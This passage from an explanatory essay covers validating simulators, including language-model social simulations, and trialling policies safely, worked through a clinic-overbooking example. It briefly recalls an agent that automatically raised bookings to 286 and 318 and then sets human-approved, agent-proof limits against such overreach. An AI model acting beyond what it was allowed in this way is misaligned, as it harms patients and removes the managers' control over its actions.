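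A good simulator can also score badly, because the clinics do not know the past results exactly. If every change really moved attendance by 1 point and each measurement had a standard error of 1 point, the recorded direction would be wrong 16% of the time. A perfect simulator would then match about 10 of the 12 recorded directions on average, and all 12 about one time in eight.

The past changes used to check a simulator also have to resemble the proposed one. The fixed-absence simulator might correctly predict the effect of every change to a reminder and still be wrong about overbooking. A period of long waits caused by a doctor's illness would test its predictions for the 250-booking schedule better than ten reminder wordings would. To support a claim about the size of an effect, the clinics also need to compare predicted sizes with real ones and count how often the simulator's intervals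 contained the real size.

With language models, training-data contamination is also a risk. Wu and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a past event even after researchers remove names from the prompt. This is less of a risk for the clinics if they never published the results of their own changes, but they still have to keep those results away from the people who write the prompts.

### A forecast made before the trial

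A forecast recorded before a real trial is the strongest of these tests, because the result cannot have influenced the builders or the model. The forecast has to be specific enough for the trial to prove it wrong. Suppose the clinics are about to try booking 220 patients a day. The fixed-absence simulator predicts that 176 will attend, and the crowding simulator predicts 167. Both figures are above the present 160, so the trial can distinguish the simulators only if the team records the predicted numbers, not just that attendance will rise.

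The team also has to write down when it will measure the result, because a count made before patients come to expect long waits would support the fixed-absence simulator whether or not it is correct.

A successful forecast tests the simulator on only one change, in one place, over one period. The main drawback of this test is that it requires a real trial, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. The test makes the most sense when the clinics expect to use the simulator for many similar decisions.

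### Is successful prediction enough?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about what such tests can establish. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper, warns that people may start using unvalidated simulators for high-stakes decisions. It argues that the field should consolidate before expanding, with shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible tests. These would let the clinics compare simulators on the same past interventions. However, a public benchmark can become less reliable because its answers may end up in the next model's training data.

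Another position paper, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, argues that even accurate predictions do not justify replacing human participants. Suppose simulated patients miss more appointments after long waits. The model might be recalling published research on waiting times, acting out a prompt that describes the patient as impatient, or responding to earlier events in the simulation. All three would produce the same figures. The paper therefore requires researchers to have an identification strategy, in which they state the assumptions that would let them tell which process produced the result, and to test those assumptions.

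But many uses do not require an explanation. If a simulator has correctly ranked dozens of reminders, the clinics can reasonably use it to choose the next one to test, whether or not it works by recalling old studies. The position paper itself accepts simulations as a source of forecasts and hypotheses, and acknowledges that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with real treatment effects.

This reply is convincing for changes similar to those the simulator has already predicted. For other changes, it matters a lot why the simulator succeeded. A model that predicts the effects of reminders well because it was trained on hundreds of reminder studies may have been trained on nothing comparable about overbooking. The clinics would then need evidence that the model represents how patients respond to waiting, since a good record on reminders doesn't show this.

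### Fractions lessons that won only in simulation

Another check is to test a policy in several simulators that make different assumptions. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed this in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) after a disappointing experiment in schools.

Researchers wanted an algorithm to choose each child's next activity, from a set of 155, in software that taught fractions to fourth and fifth graders. More than 1,000 pupils worked through activities in a partly random order. The researchers fitted a model of learning to the records of their work, used it to find a teaching policy, and simulated the policy's results with the same model. In simulation, the adaptive policy looked better than ordinary teaching sequences. The researchers then tried five policies with more than 300 pupils and found no significant differences in the final test scores.

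One problem was that the policy was tested in the same model it had been designed to do well in. The simulation also assumed that every pupil would complete 40 activities. In the classroom, pupils completed an average of about 48 under a simple baseline policy and 28 or fewer under each of the others, partly because the baseline used quicker problems. The extra practice may have made up for the baseline's lack of adaptation.

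The robust evaluation matrix has a row for each policy and a column for each simulator. Here is a small one for the clinics, showing how many patients attend each day. The threshold simulator assumes that patients tolerate 10% overbooking, after which each further percentage point of overbooking adds 1.2 percentage points of absence. The call-fatigue simulator assumes that patients get used to reminder calls, which halves the benefit of the calls, and that crowding has no effect.

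| Policy | Fixed absence | Crowding | Threshold | Call fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Call every patient | 180 | 180 | 180 | 170 |
| Book 220 patients | 176 | 167 | 176 | 176 |
| Book 250 patients | 200 | 175 | 155 | 200 |

An agent that used only the fixed-absence simulator would book 250 patients. The matrix shows that this could leave the clinics worse off than they are now, while calling everyone beats present practice in every column and has the best worst case. If the agent averaged the columns, it would still choose overbooking, because booking 250 patients averages 182.5 and calling everyone averages 177.5. An average also treats the four simulators as equally likely to be right, which nobody has shown.

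In two case studies, Doroudi and colleagues showed how they could have used the matrix to flag the disappointing policy in advance, and how they could use it to identify a promising one in a different learning task. They then used it to choose a policy for a new classroom trial. This policy gave each pupil the activities that had taken the least time in earlier lessons, and skipped any whose skills the pupil had probably already mastered. The simulators predicted that it would beat the baseline by between 0.31 and 2.23 points on a 16-point test, and most predicted at least one point.

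In the trial of 220 pupils, those taught with the new policy scored 7.97 on average, compared with 8.12 for those taught with the baseline. They had improved slightly more since the initial test, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but the difference was not significant. A trial of this size could have missed a small benefit, but it did not show the improvement that most of the simulators had predicted.

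All the simulators were wrong in the same way because they took the time for each activity from old records. Some activities were quick in those records partly because pupils had practised a lot before reaching them, and they took much longer when the new policy put them first. The pupils in the trial also differed from the earlier ones, and a later analysis predicted a much smaller benefit for pupils from one school district. The researchers had tried to guard against such differences by fitting their models to different groups of pupils, but this was not enough.

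The matrix is therefore more useful when the simulators disagree. They disagree about 250 bookings, so the clinics know what they need to find out. Their agreement about calls is less informative, because all four might rely on records of calls by receptionists, while the agent plans to use a synthetic voice. The clinics could ask someone outside the team to identify an assumption that all four share, and then build a fifth simulator that assumes the opposite.

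### Necessity and sufficiency

Even a correct average effect does not show which patients a policy helps or how many of them needed it. Goyal and colleagues propose two additional measures. The probability of necessity applies to cases where a possible cause was present and the harm occurred, and gives the chance that the harm would not have occurred without that cause. The probability of sufficiency applies to cases with neither the cause nor the harm, and gives the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the harm. If p₁ is the rate of harm with the cause and p₀ the rate without it, then

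PN = 1 − p₀ / p₁ and PS = 1 − (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀).

For the clinics, the cause is the lack of a reminder call and the harm is a missed appointment. Without calls, 40 of 200 patients miss their appointments (p₁ = 0.20), and with calls 20 do (p₀ = 0.10). The probability of necessity (PN) is 0.5, because a call would have brought in 20 of the 40 patients who missed their appointments. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.11, because 20 of the 180 patients who attend after a call would have missed their appointments without one.

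A PN of 0.5 means that calls could solve half the present problem, so the clinics need another policy for the rest. A PS of 0.11 means that most calls go to people who didn't need them, so it may be worth calling only patients at high risk. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a bot that answers uncivil messages, with a PN of 0.73 and a PS of 0.24. The bot would have prevented most cases of severe harassment, but about three-quarters of the discussions that stayed civil with it would have stayed civil anyway. Goyal and colleagues suggest using such a bot mainly in discussions that show early warning signs.

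The formulas require that nothing else influenced who received the intervention, which a simulated experiment can ensure. They also assume that the intervention never makes anyone worse off. Suppose calls bring in 25 patients a day but irritate 5 others into staying away. Attendance still rises from 160 to 180, but the true PN is 25/40, or 0.63, and the formula gives only a lower bound. A real trial that compares average attendance cannot reveal those 5 patients, but a simulator can, because it can run the same patient with and without a call. Knowing about them could lead managers to prefer a policy that brings in 20 patients and drives nobody away.

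A simulator must be more accurate to estimate these measures than to estimate an average effect. If calls in reality cut absence from 20% to 16%, a simulator that predicts a fall from 40% to 36% gets the 4-point effect right but gives a PN of 0.10 instead of 0.20. The claim that particular patients would be worse off is even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a call. Managers should treat that claim as a reason to ask patients about the calls.

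### Letting patients find the mistakes

Luo and colleagues argue that people affected by a policy should help design and validate the simulation and interpret its results, partly because they may notice faulty assumptions that technical reviewers miss. At the clinics, a patient who stopped coming after two long waits could have identified the cause missing from the fixed-absence simulator, even though it could not be found in years of booking records.

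Luo and colleagues want this participation to begin before anyone builds the model, while the scenarios and outcomes are still undecided. Patients might insist on counting those who miss care as well as those who attend, which would make the 250-booking schedule look much worse. A survey run after the managers have chosen the outcomes would come too late to influence that choice. The clinics would also need to reach people who no longer attend, since anyone recruited in the waiting room has put up with the wait.

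Simulations of marginalised groups may also rely on past records that reflect discrimination, and Luo and colleagues believe that more data of the same kind cannot correct this. If the clinics rarely offered interpreters, their records would show that patients who needed one often missed appointments. A simulator fitted to those records might predict that these patients would miss appointments even with an interpreter, and recommend overbooking their slots.

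Luo and colleagues count any divergence between the simulation and what a community reports as a failure of the model. That goes too far if it means the reports are always right, because people can be wrong about what they would do. Patients might say they would never skip an appointment because of a wait, and then skip one. But a divergence is a good reason to investigate before acting, especially when the simulator has never predicted a similar change.

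They also argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and that affected people need the results in plain language and a formal way to contest them. For the clinics, a patient panel could see the forecast before the managers approve the schedule and require a test of any assumption it doubts. The panel would need to know what the simulator leaves out, such as the waiting room, because a forecast of 200 patients a day would not reveal the omission.

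## How should a policy that passed simulation be tried for real?

A simulator that passes every check can still go out of date if patients' habits change, a bus route closes or another clinic opens nearby. Such a change in the system is called drift. The clinics therefore need to try a new policy in a way that limits the harm if the simulator is wrong and reveals when a simulator has stopped being accurate.

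### Four responses to drift

Parikh and colleagues, who described the shop that keeps selling out, studied an operator that runs many similar units, such as shops, with the help of one simulator. The simulator was exactly right when its builders calibrated it, but something unrecorded, such as local demand, has drifted since then. The operator can respond in four ways:

1. Keep following the policy that the simulator originally recommended.
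2. Recalibrate the simulator with data from current operations and follow its new recommendations.
3. Explore, by trying other actions at any unit whenever the data suggest it.
4. Experiment, by trying other actions at random on a sample of units, for a fixed period and within a budget.

Unlike exploration, the experiment has a budget that limits how much it would lose according to the current simulator. The operator can calculate this loss before starting.

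The original policy is still the best one if nothing has changed. When something has changed, recalibration works only if current data show the change. Suppose calling every patient brings in 180 people a day and texting them would bring in 170, so the clinics make calls. The daily number that texts would bring in then rises by one each month, so texts match calls after ten months and are better from then on. But the clinics send no texts, so their records don't show this improvement. A simulator that estimates each action separately will still predict 170 for texts, however often the clinics recalibrate it.

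At 20 working days a month, the clinics lose 1,100 attendances in the first ten months after texts catch up, and 4,200 in the first twenty. Parikh and colleagues prove, for a similar example with two actions, that the loss can grow with the square of the elapsed time. Recalibration can still detect the drift if the simulator correctly represents a common cause. For example, if texts work better because people have stopped answering their phones, a fall in answered calls could indicate the drift.

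### Why detection has a price

Without such a clue, the clinics can detect the drift only by sending some texts, because until then their records will be the same whether or not patients now respond better to texts.

Parikh and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum average loss. Suppose there are ten clinics of equal size, and the smallest possible trial, one day of texts at one clinic, loses one attendance if nothing has changed. Any method with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change must then lose an average of at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75 attendances when nothing has changed. The actual loss would be far higher, because one day of texts at one clinic provides very little evidence about their effect.

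### The vending machines

Parikh and colleagues compared the strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. Each machine's daily order could be one of six sizes. When unsold items stayed saleable for several days, a bad order cost little, and no strategy improved on the original policy by more than 4%.

The next table shows the change in profit for items that spoil quickly, compared with keeping the original policy. Demand has risen above what the machines stock, so the rise doesn't show up in sales. The figures for shifts are medians over five speeds of change. The two exploring methods are upper confidence bound, which favours actions with uncertain results, and Thompson sampling, which chooses actions using a random draw from the plausible estimates.

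| Strategy | Demand shifts at few machines | Demand shifts at most machines | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | +16% | +51% | +1% |
| Explore (upper confidence bound) | −5% | +35% | −26% |
| Explore (Thompson sampling) | −42% | +50% | −95% |
| Experiment | +11% | +72% | −1% |

Experiments did best when mistakes were expensive and the shift was widespread. Across the 25 versions of that situation, including those where current sales revealed part of the shift, an experimenting strategy came first in 16 and Thompson sampling in 8. When nothing had changed, experiments earned only about 2% less profit than recalibration, close to the 1.4% to 1.8% loss the simulator had predicted. They were less useful when the change didn't last. In a smaller fleet of 27 machines, their lead over recalibration fell from 25% to 2% when demand reversed every 256 days.

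The simulator helped in deciding whether to experiment and in estimating the cost, but not in choosing which experiment to run, since picking at random from the same list did equally well.

This evidence also comes from simulation and uses no real sales data. The researchers tuned the experiments' settings on some of the same situations used to test them, but kept each exploring method at one setting throughout, which probably favoured the experiments. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any real business. The argument about untried actions doesn't depend on them, though, and overbooking resembles the case where experiments did best, because a mistake does a lot of harm and could affect every clinic.

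### Adopting only what the data support

Before a live trial, the agent can check whether existing records already justify the change. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a rule for this. The user sets a minimum value, such as that of the present policy, and an acceptable error rate, such as 5%. The algorithm uses importance weighting to estimate the new policy's value from the records, then calculates a lower confidence bound on that value. If the bound is at least the minimum, the algorithm proposes the new policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and the present policy stays in place.

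Suppose the agent applies this rule to the 2,000 patients whom a computer picked at random for a call. The algorithm uses a fifth of their records to find one candidate policy and the other 1,600 to test it. If 84% of the patients in the test attended, the lower bound is 84 − 1.645 × 0.92, or 82.5%. This is above the present attendance of 80%, so the agent can propose calling everyone. The schedule with 250 bookings would fail the test because it has no overlap with the records.

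It matters that only one candidate is tested, because testing two on the same records at 5% each could raise the chance of accepting a bad policy to 10%. Repeating the whole procedure also adds risk, which the original paper understated. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit on this risk to the number of rounds times the error rate. At 5% per round, an agent that looks for an improvement every month could have up to a 60% chance of accepting at least one bad policy in a year.

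The rule needs more data than an ordinary search. In a standard test problem of driving a weak car up a hill, the strictest version needed 900 recorded attempts to find an improvement, or 400 when the algorithm limited how far the new policy could depart from the old one. Versions based on statistical approximations needed as few as 50, and every version wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time in that problem. All versions assume that the system does not change, so the guarantee does not cover drift or patients' gradual reaction to longer waits.

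Newer methods make the rule more flexible. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets a policy defer to the present one for some people and not others. Its algorithm finds the policies that look nearly as good as the best one and can defer wherever those policies disagree. The clinics might then call every high-risk patient and leave the others to the staff's judgement. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which concerns how many answers a language model should generate before choosing one, tests several candidates at once. It computes lower bounds on the candidates' improvements that hold for all of them together, and it keeps the present policy if none of the bounds is positive.

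*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard for an AI system that writes its own policies. A language model writes stock-ordering rules as readable code, and software replays each rule on past demand. A new rule replaces the baseline only if a confidence interval supports the improvement. The researchers warn that real results can differ from replayed ones because future demand may change. Testing overbooking by replaying old appointments has a further problem, because the same patients would turn up in the replay however long the waits became.

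### How many patients a trial needs

For most new policies, the evidence has to come from a live trial. To compare two rates of missed appointments, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a fall from 20% to 18%, this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.148) / 0.0004, or about 6,000 patients per group, which is why the trial of a new reminder wording would take 60 working days. Detecting a fall of only 1 point would take about four times as long, or roughly a year.

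Old records can shorten the trial. If they show which patients are at high risk of missing appointments, the clinics can remove the variation in attendance that comes from risk. With the two risk groups used earlier, where 40% and 10% of patients miss their appointments if nobody calls them, this reduces the number of patients the trial needs by about 12%.

### When a plain A/B test picks the wrong policy

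The usual analysis of an A/B test compares the average outcomes of the two groups, which can waste information. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) simulated tests of video recommendation algorithms using data from the app Kuaishou. The data included how much of nearly every video each user watched, so the researchers knew which algorithm was better. When the two algorithms were similar, the plain A/B test picked the worse one in 27.49% of 10,000 trials. Offline evaluation, which used importance weighting on one algorithm's records to estimate the other's performance, picked the worse one in 9.05%.

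The A/B test estimated each algorithm's performance more accurately, but what matters for choosing between them is the difference. The variance of that difference is

Var(Â − B̂) = Var(Â) + Var(B̂) − 2 Cov(Â, B̂),

where Â and B̂ are the two estimates. In an A/B test the estimates come from separate groups of people, so their covariance is zero. The offline estimates came from the same records, so their errors tended to rise and fall together and partly cancelled out.

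The clinics still need the trial, because their records may lack two advantages that the offline records had. An algorithm chose the videos with known probabilities, so there was no confounding, and the two algorithms overlapped well.

The better lesson is to analyse the trial differently. Konishi and colleagues multiply each outcome in both groups by

(π_A − π_B) / (π_A + π_B),

where π_A and π_B are the probabilities that each algorithm would have taken the action that led to it. They then add the two groups' averages. Actions that both algorithms were equally likely to take have a weight of zero, so they no longer add noise. With moderately similar algorithms, this method needed between 100 and 200 observations to bring the error rate down to 5%, while the plain comparison needed 350 to 400.

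The saving can be even larger for the clinics. Suppose two rules for choosing whom to call agree on nine patients out of ten. Those patients get the same treatment under either rule, so the clinics can compare the rules using only the other patients, which cuts the number of appointments needed to about a tenth.

*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2026) presents a related method for policies that make a sequence of decisions about each person. The method can remain unbiased even when some actions are possible under only one of the policies, and it reduces to the ordinary comparison when the policies have nothing in common. But it assumes that the treatment of one person does not affect another, which is roughly true for reminder calls but not for overbooking.

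### Patients who share a queue

Suppose the clinics test overbooking by randomly assigning half the patients to sessions overbooked by 25% and the other half to ordinary sessions, but everyone waits in the same queue for the same doctors. Together, the sessions have 225 patients booked for 200 slots. If the crowding simulator is right, absence rises to 25% in both groups. The agent sees no difference between the groups and concludes that overbooking doesn't affect absence. But if the clinics then overbook every session by 25%, absence will rise to 30%.

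This problem is called interference, which means one person's treatment affects another's outcome. The remedy here is to randomise whole clinics, so that everyone in a queue is under the same rule. The clinics should also be far enough apart that patients who dislike the wait at one don't book at another. Parikh and colleagues give the same warning about shops that share customers.

Randomising by clinic makes the trial much less precise, because the comparison is between ten clinics instead of thousands of patients. Suppose absence rates at the clinics normally differ with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With five clinics in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2 × 3² / 5), or 1.9 points, even if the trial lasts for years. The trial can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about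 70 clinics.

Old records are much more valuable in this design because they let the clinics compare each site with its own past, which removes the lasting differences between sites. If the change from one period to the next has a standard deviation of only 1 point, a trial in the same ten clinics can detect a difference of about 2 points, provided it runs long enough for chance variation among patients to average out. That difference matches the limit on absence in the managers' plan, so the trial becomes worth running.

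### A staged rollout

A trial at five clinics could still harm many people if the agent has made an obvious mistake, so it makes sense to start smaller. Here is one possible rollout for overbooking by 10%, which means 22 bookings for each clinic's 20 slots.

| Stage | What changes for patients | Who approves it | What the agent may change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running, one month | Nothing | The operations manager | Any proposed schedule, since none takes effect |
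| One clinic, two months | 22 bookings a day at that clinic | The manager and the clinic's doctors | Which slots get the two extra bookings |
| Five clinics chosen at random, six months | 22 bookings a day at those clinics | The managers, after the patient panel has seen the forecast | Nothing, except to stop overbooking |
| Expansion, one more clinic each month | 22 bookings a day at each new clinic | The managers, after reading the separate evaluator's report | Only reductions in overbooking |
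| Normal use | The old rule stays at two clinics | The managers, once a year | Only reductions in overbooking |

During parallel running, the agent produces a schedule every day, but staff keep using their own. Comparing the agent's schedule with what happens can reveal bookings in closed rooms, missing data or poor forecasts of absence under the current rule. It cannot show how patients would react to longer waits, because nobody is made to wait longer.

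The single-clinic stage tests whether the procedure works with real patients and staff. It is too small to measure the benefit, so the managers should use it to look for practical problems and unexpected harm. The five-clinic trial then measures the effect. The booking rule has to stay fixed during that trial, or nobody will know which version produced the result.

Once the new rule is in normal use, two clinics keep the old one so that the managers can see whether overbooking still helps as conditions change. Those two clinics lose any benefit of the new rule, but Parikh and colleagues' argument shows why some such loss is unavoidable. The clinics can take turns keeping the old rule, as long as each turn is long enough for patients to adjust.

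The agent may reduce overbooking without permission but never increase it. This restriction would have prevented the automatic increases to 286 and 318 bookings in the earlier example. A lower-risk change, such as rewording reminder calls, needs less supervision. A manager could approve a list of wordings once and let the agent test them on randomly chosen patients, as long as the agent can't add to the list.

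### Limits that stop the trial

The managers should set the stopping limits before the trial starts, and software that the agent cannot edit should enforce them. Waiting time is the best early warning for overbooking, because it rises well before absences do. For example, the software might pause overbooking at any clinic where, for three days in a row, more than one patient in ten waits over an hour.

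A limit on absence should allow for chance variation. The five trial clinics book 110 patients a day, or 550 a week. If 20% of patients stay away on average, the weekly rate will vary with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A limit of 25% would cause a false alarm in about 4% of six-month trials, if absences are independent. If the average rose to 30%, the weekly rate would almost certainly cross the limit within a week, and if it rose to 24%, as the crowding simulator predicts, the rate would probably cross within two months. A storm could also push absence above 25%, so the managers should check whether the other five clinics had the same rise.

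These limits are for detecting harm. The managers should judge the benefit only on the date set in the plan, because stopping early when the results look good can produce false positives.

The clinics also need a practical way to stop the trial. The old booking software needs to keep working, and someone on duty must have the authority to switch back to it. But the policy's effects may continue after the switch. If patients book three weeks ahead, the waiting rooms may stay crowded for that long, and the clinics would need extra staff or permission to move some appointments. Patients who have learned to expect long waits may also take months to return.

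### Changes that nobody can undo or try on a small scale

Some changes cannot go through these stages. If the clinics sell a building, they may not be able to buy it back if patients do not follow the doctors to another site. A city also cannot open a small part of a rail tunnel to see whether people use it.

Other changes can start small but behave differently at full scale. When five of the ten clinics overbook, patients who dislike the wait may go to one of the other five. Once all ten overbook, those patients have no alternative, and more of them may go without care than the trial suggested. Expanding one clinic at a time gives the managers a chance to notice this before the last clinic switches.

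It can be worth paying to delay the final step of a change that cannot be undone. Suppose closing a site saves $300,000 a year if its patients follow the doctors elsewhere, but adds $400,000 a year in costs if many don't. If the managers think there is a 60% chance that patients will follow, closing the site gains an average of 0.6 × 300,000 − 0.4 × 400,000 = $20,000 a year, so an agent that maximised the expected result would sell the building. The managers could instead move the doctors out for a year but keep the building, and sell it only if patients follow. If a year is long enough to find out, the average gain from then on is 0.6 × 300,000 = $180,000 a year, but the managers must pay for an empty building and risk a year of harm.

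The 60% in this example has to come from evidence about patients, not from the share of simulated runs in which they follow the doctors, because that share depends on what the modeller assumed. But simulation can show that the decision depends mainly on whether patients will travel. The clinics can study that separately with a trial of travel vouchers, or with a survey like the one McFadden's team gave commuters before the San Francisco railway opened. Simulation can also rule out plans that fail under every plausible assumption, and let staff rehearse how they would respond if the closure went badly.

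Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A city in an epidemic can't spend six months on a trial while people are dying, so it may have to act largely on simulations. It can choose measures that do tolerably well in all the credible simulators and are as easy to reverse as possible. It can also set an early date to reconsider them, since the US COVID-19 scenarios held for only about 22 weeks on average.

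An agent should not take an irreversible step alone, however well the step did in simulation. The clinics' agent can prepare the case for closing a site, but its account should not be able to end a lease, dismiss staff or delete patient records. Someone accountable for the result should decide whether to close the site, after seeing which assumptions, if changed, would reverse the recommendation.
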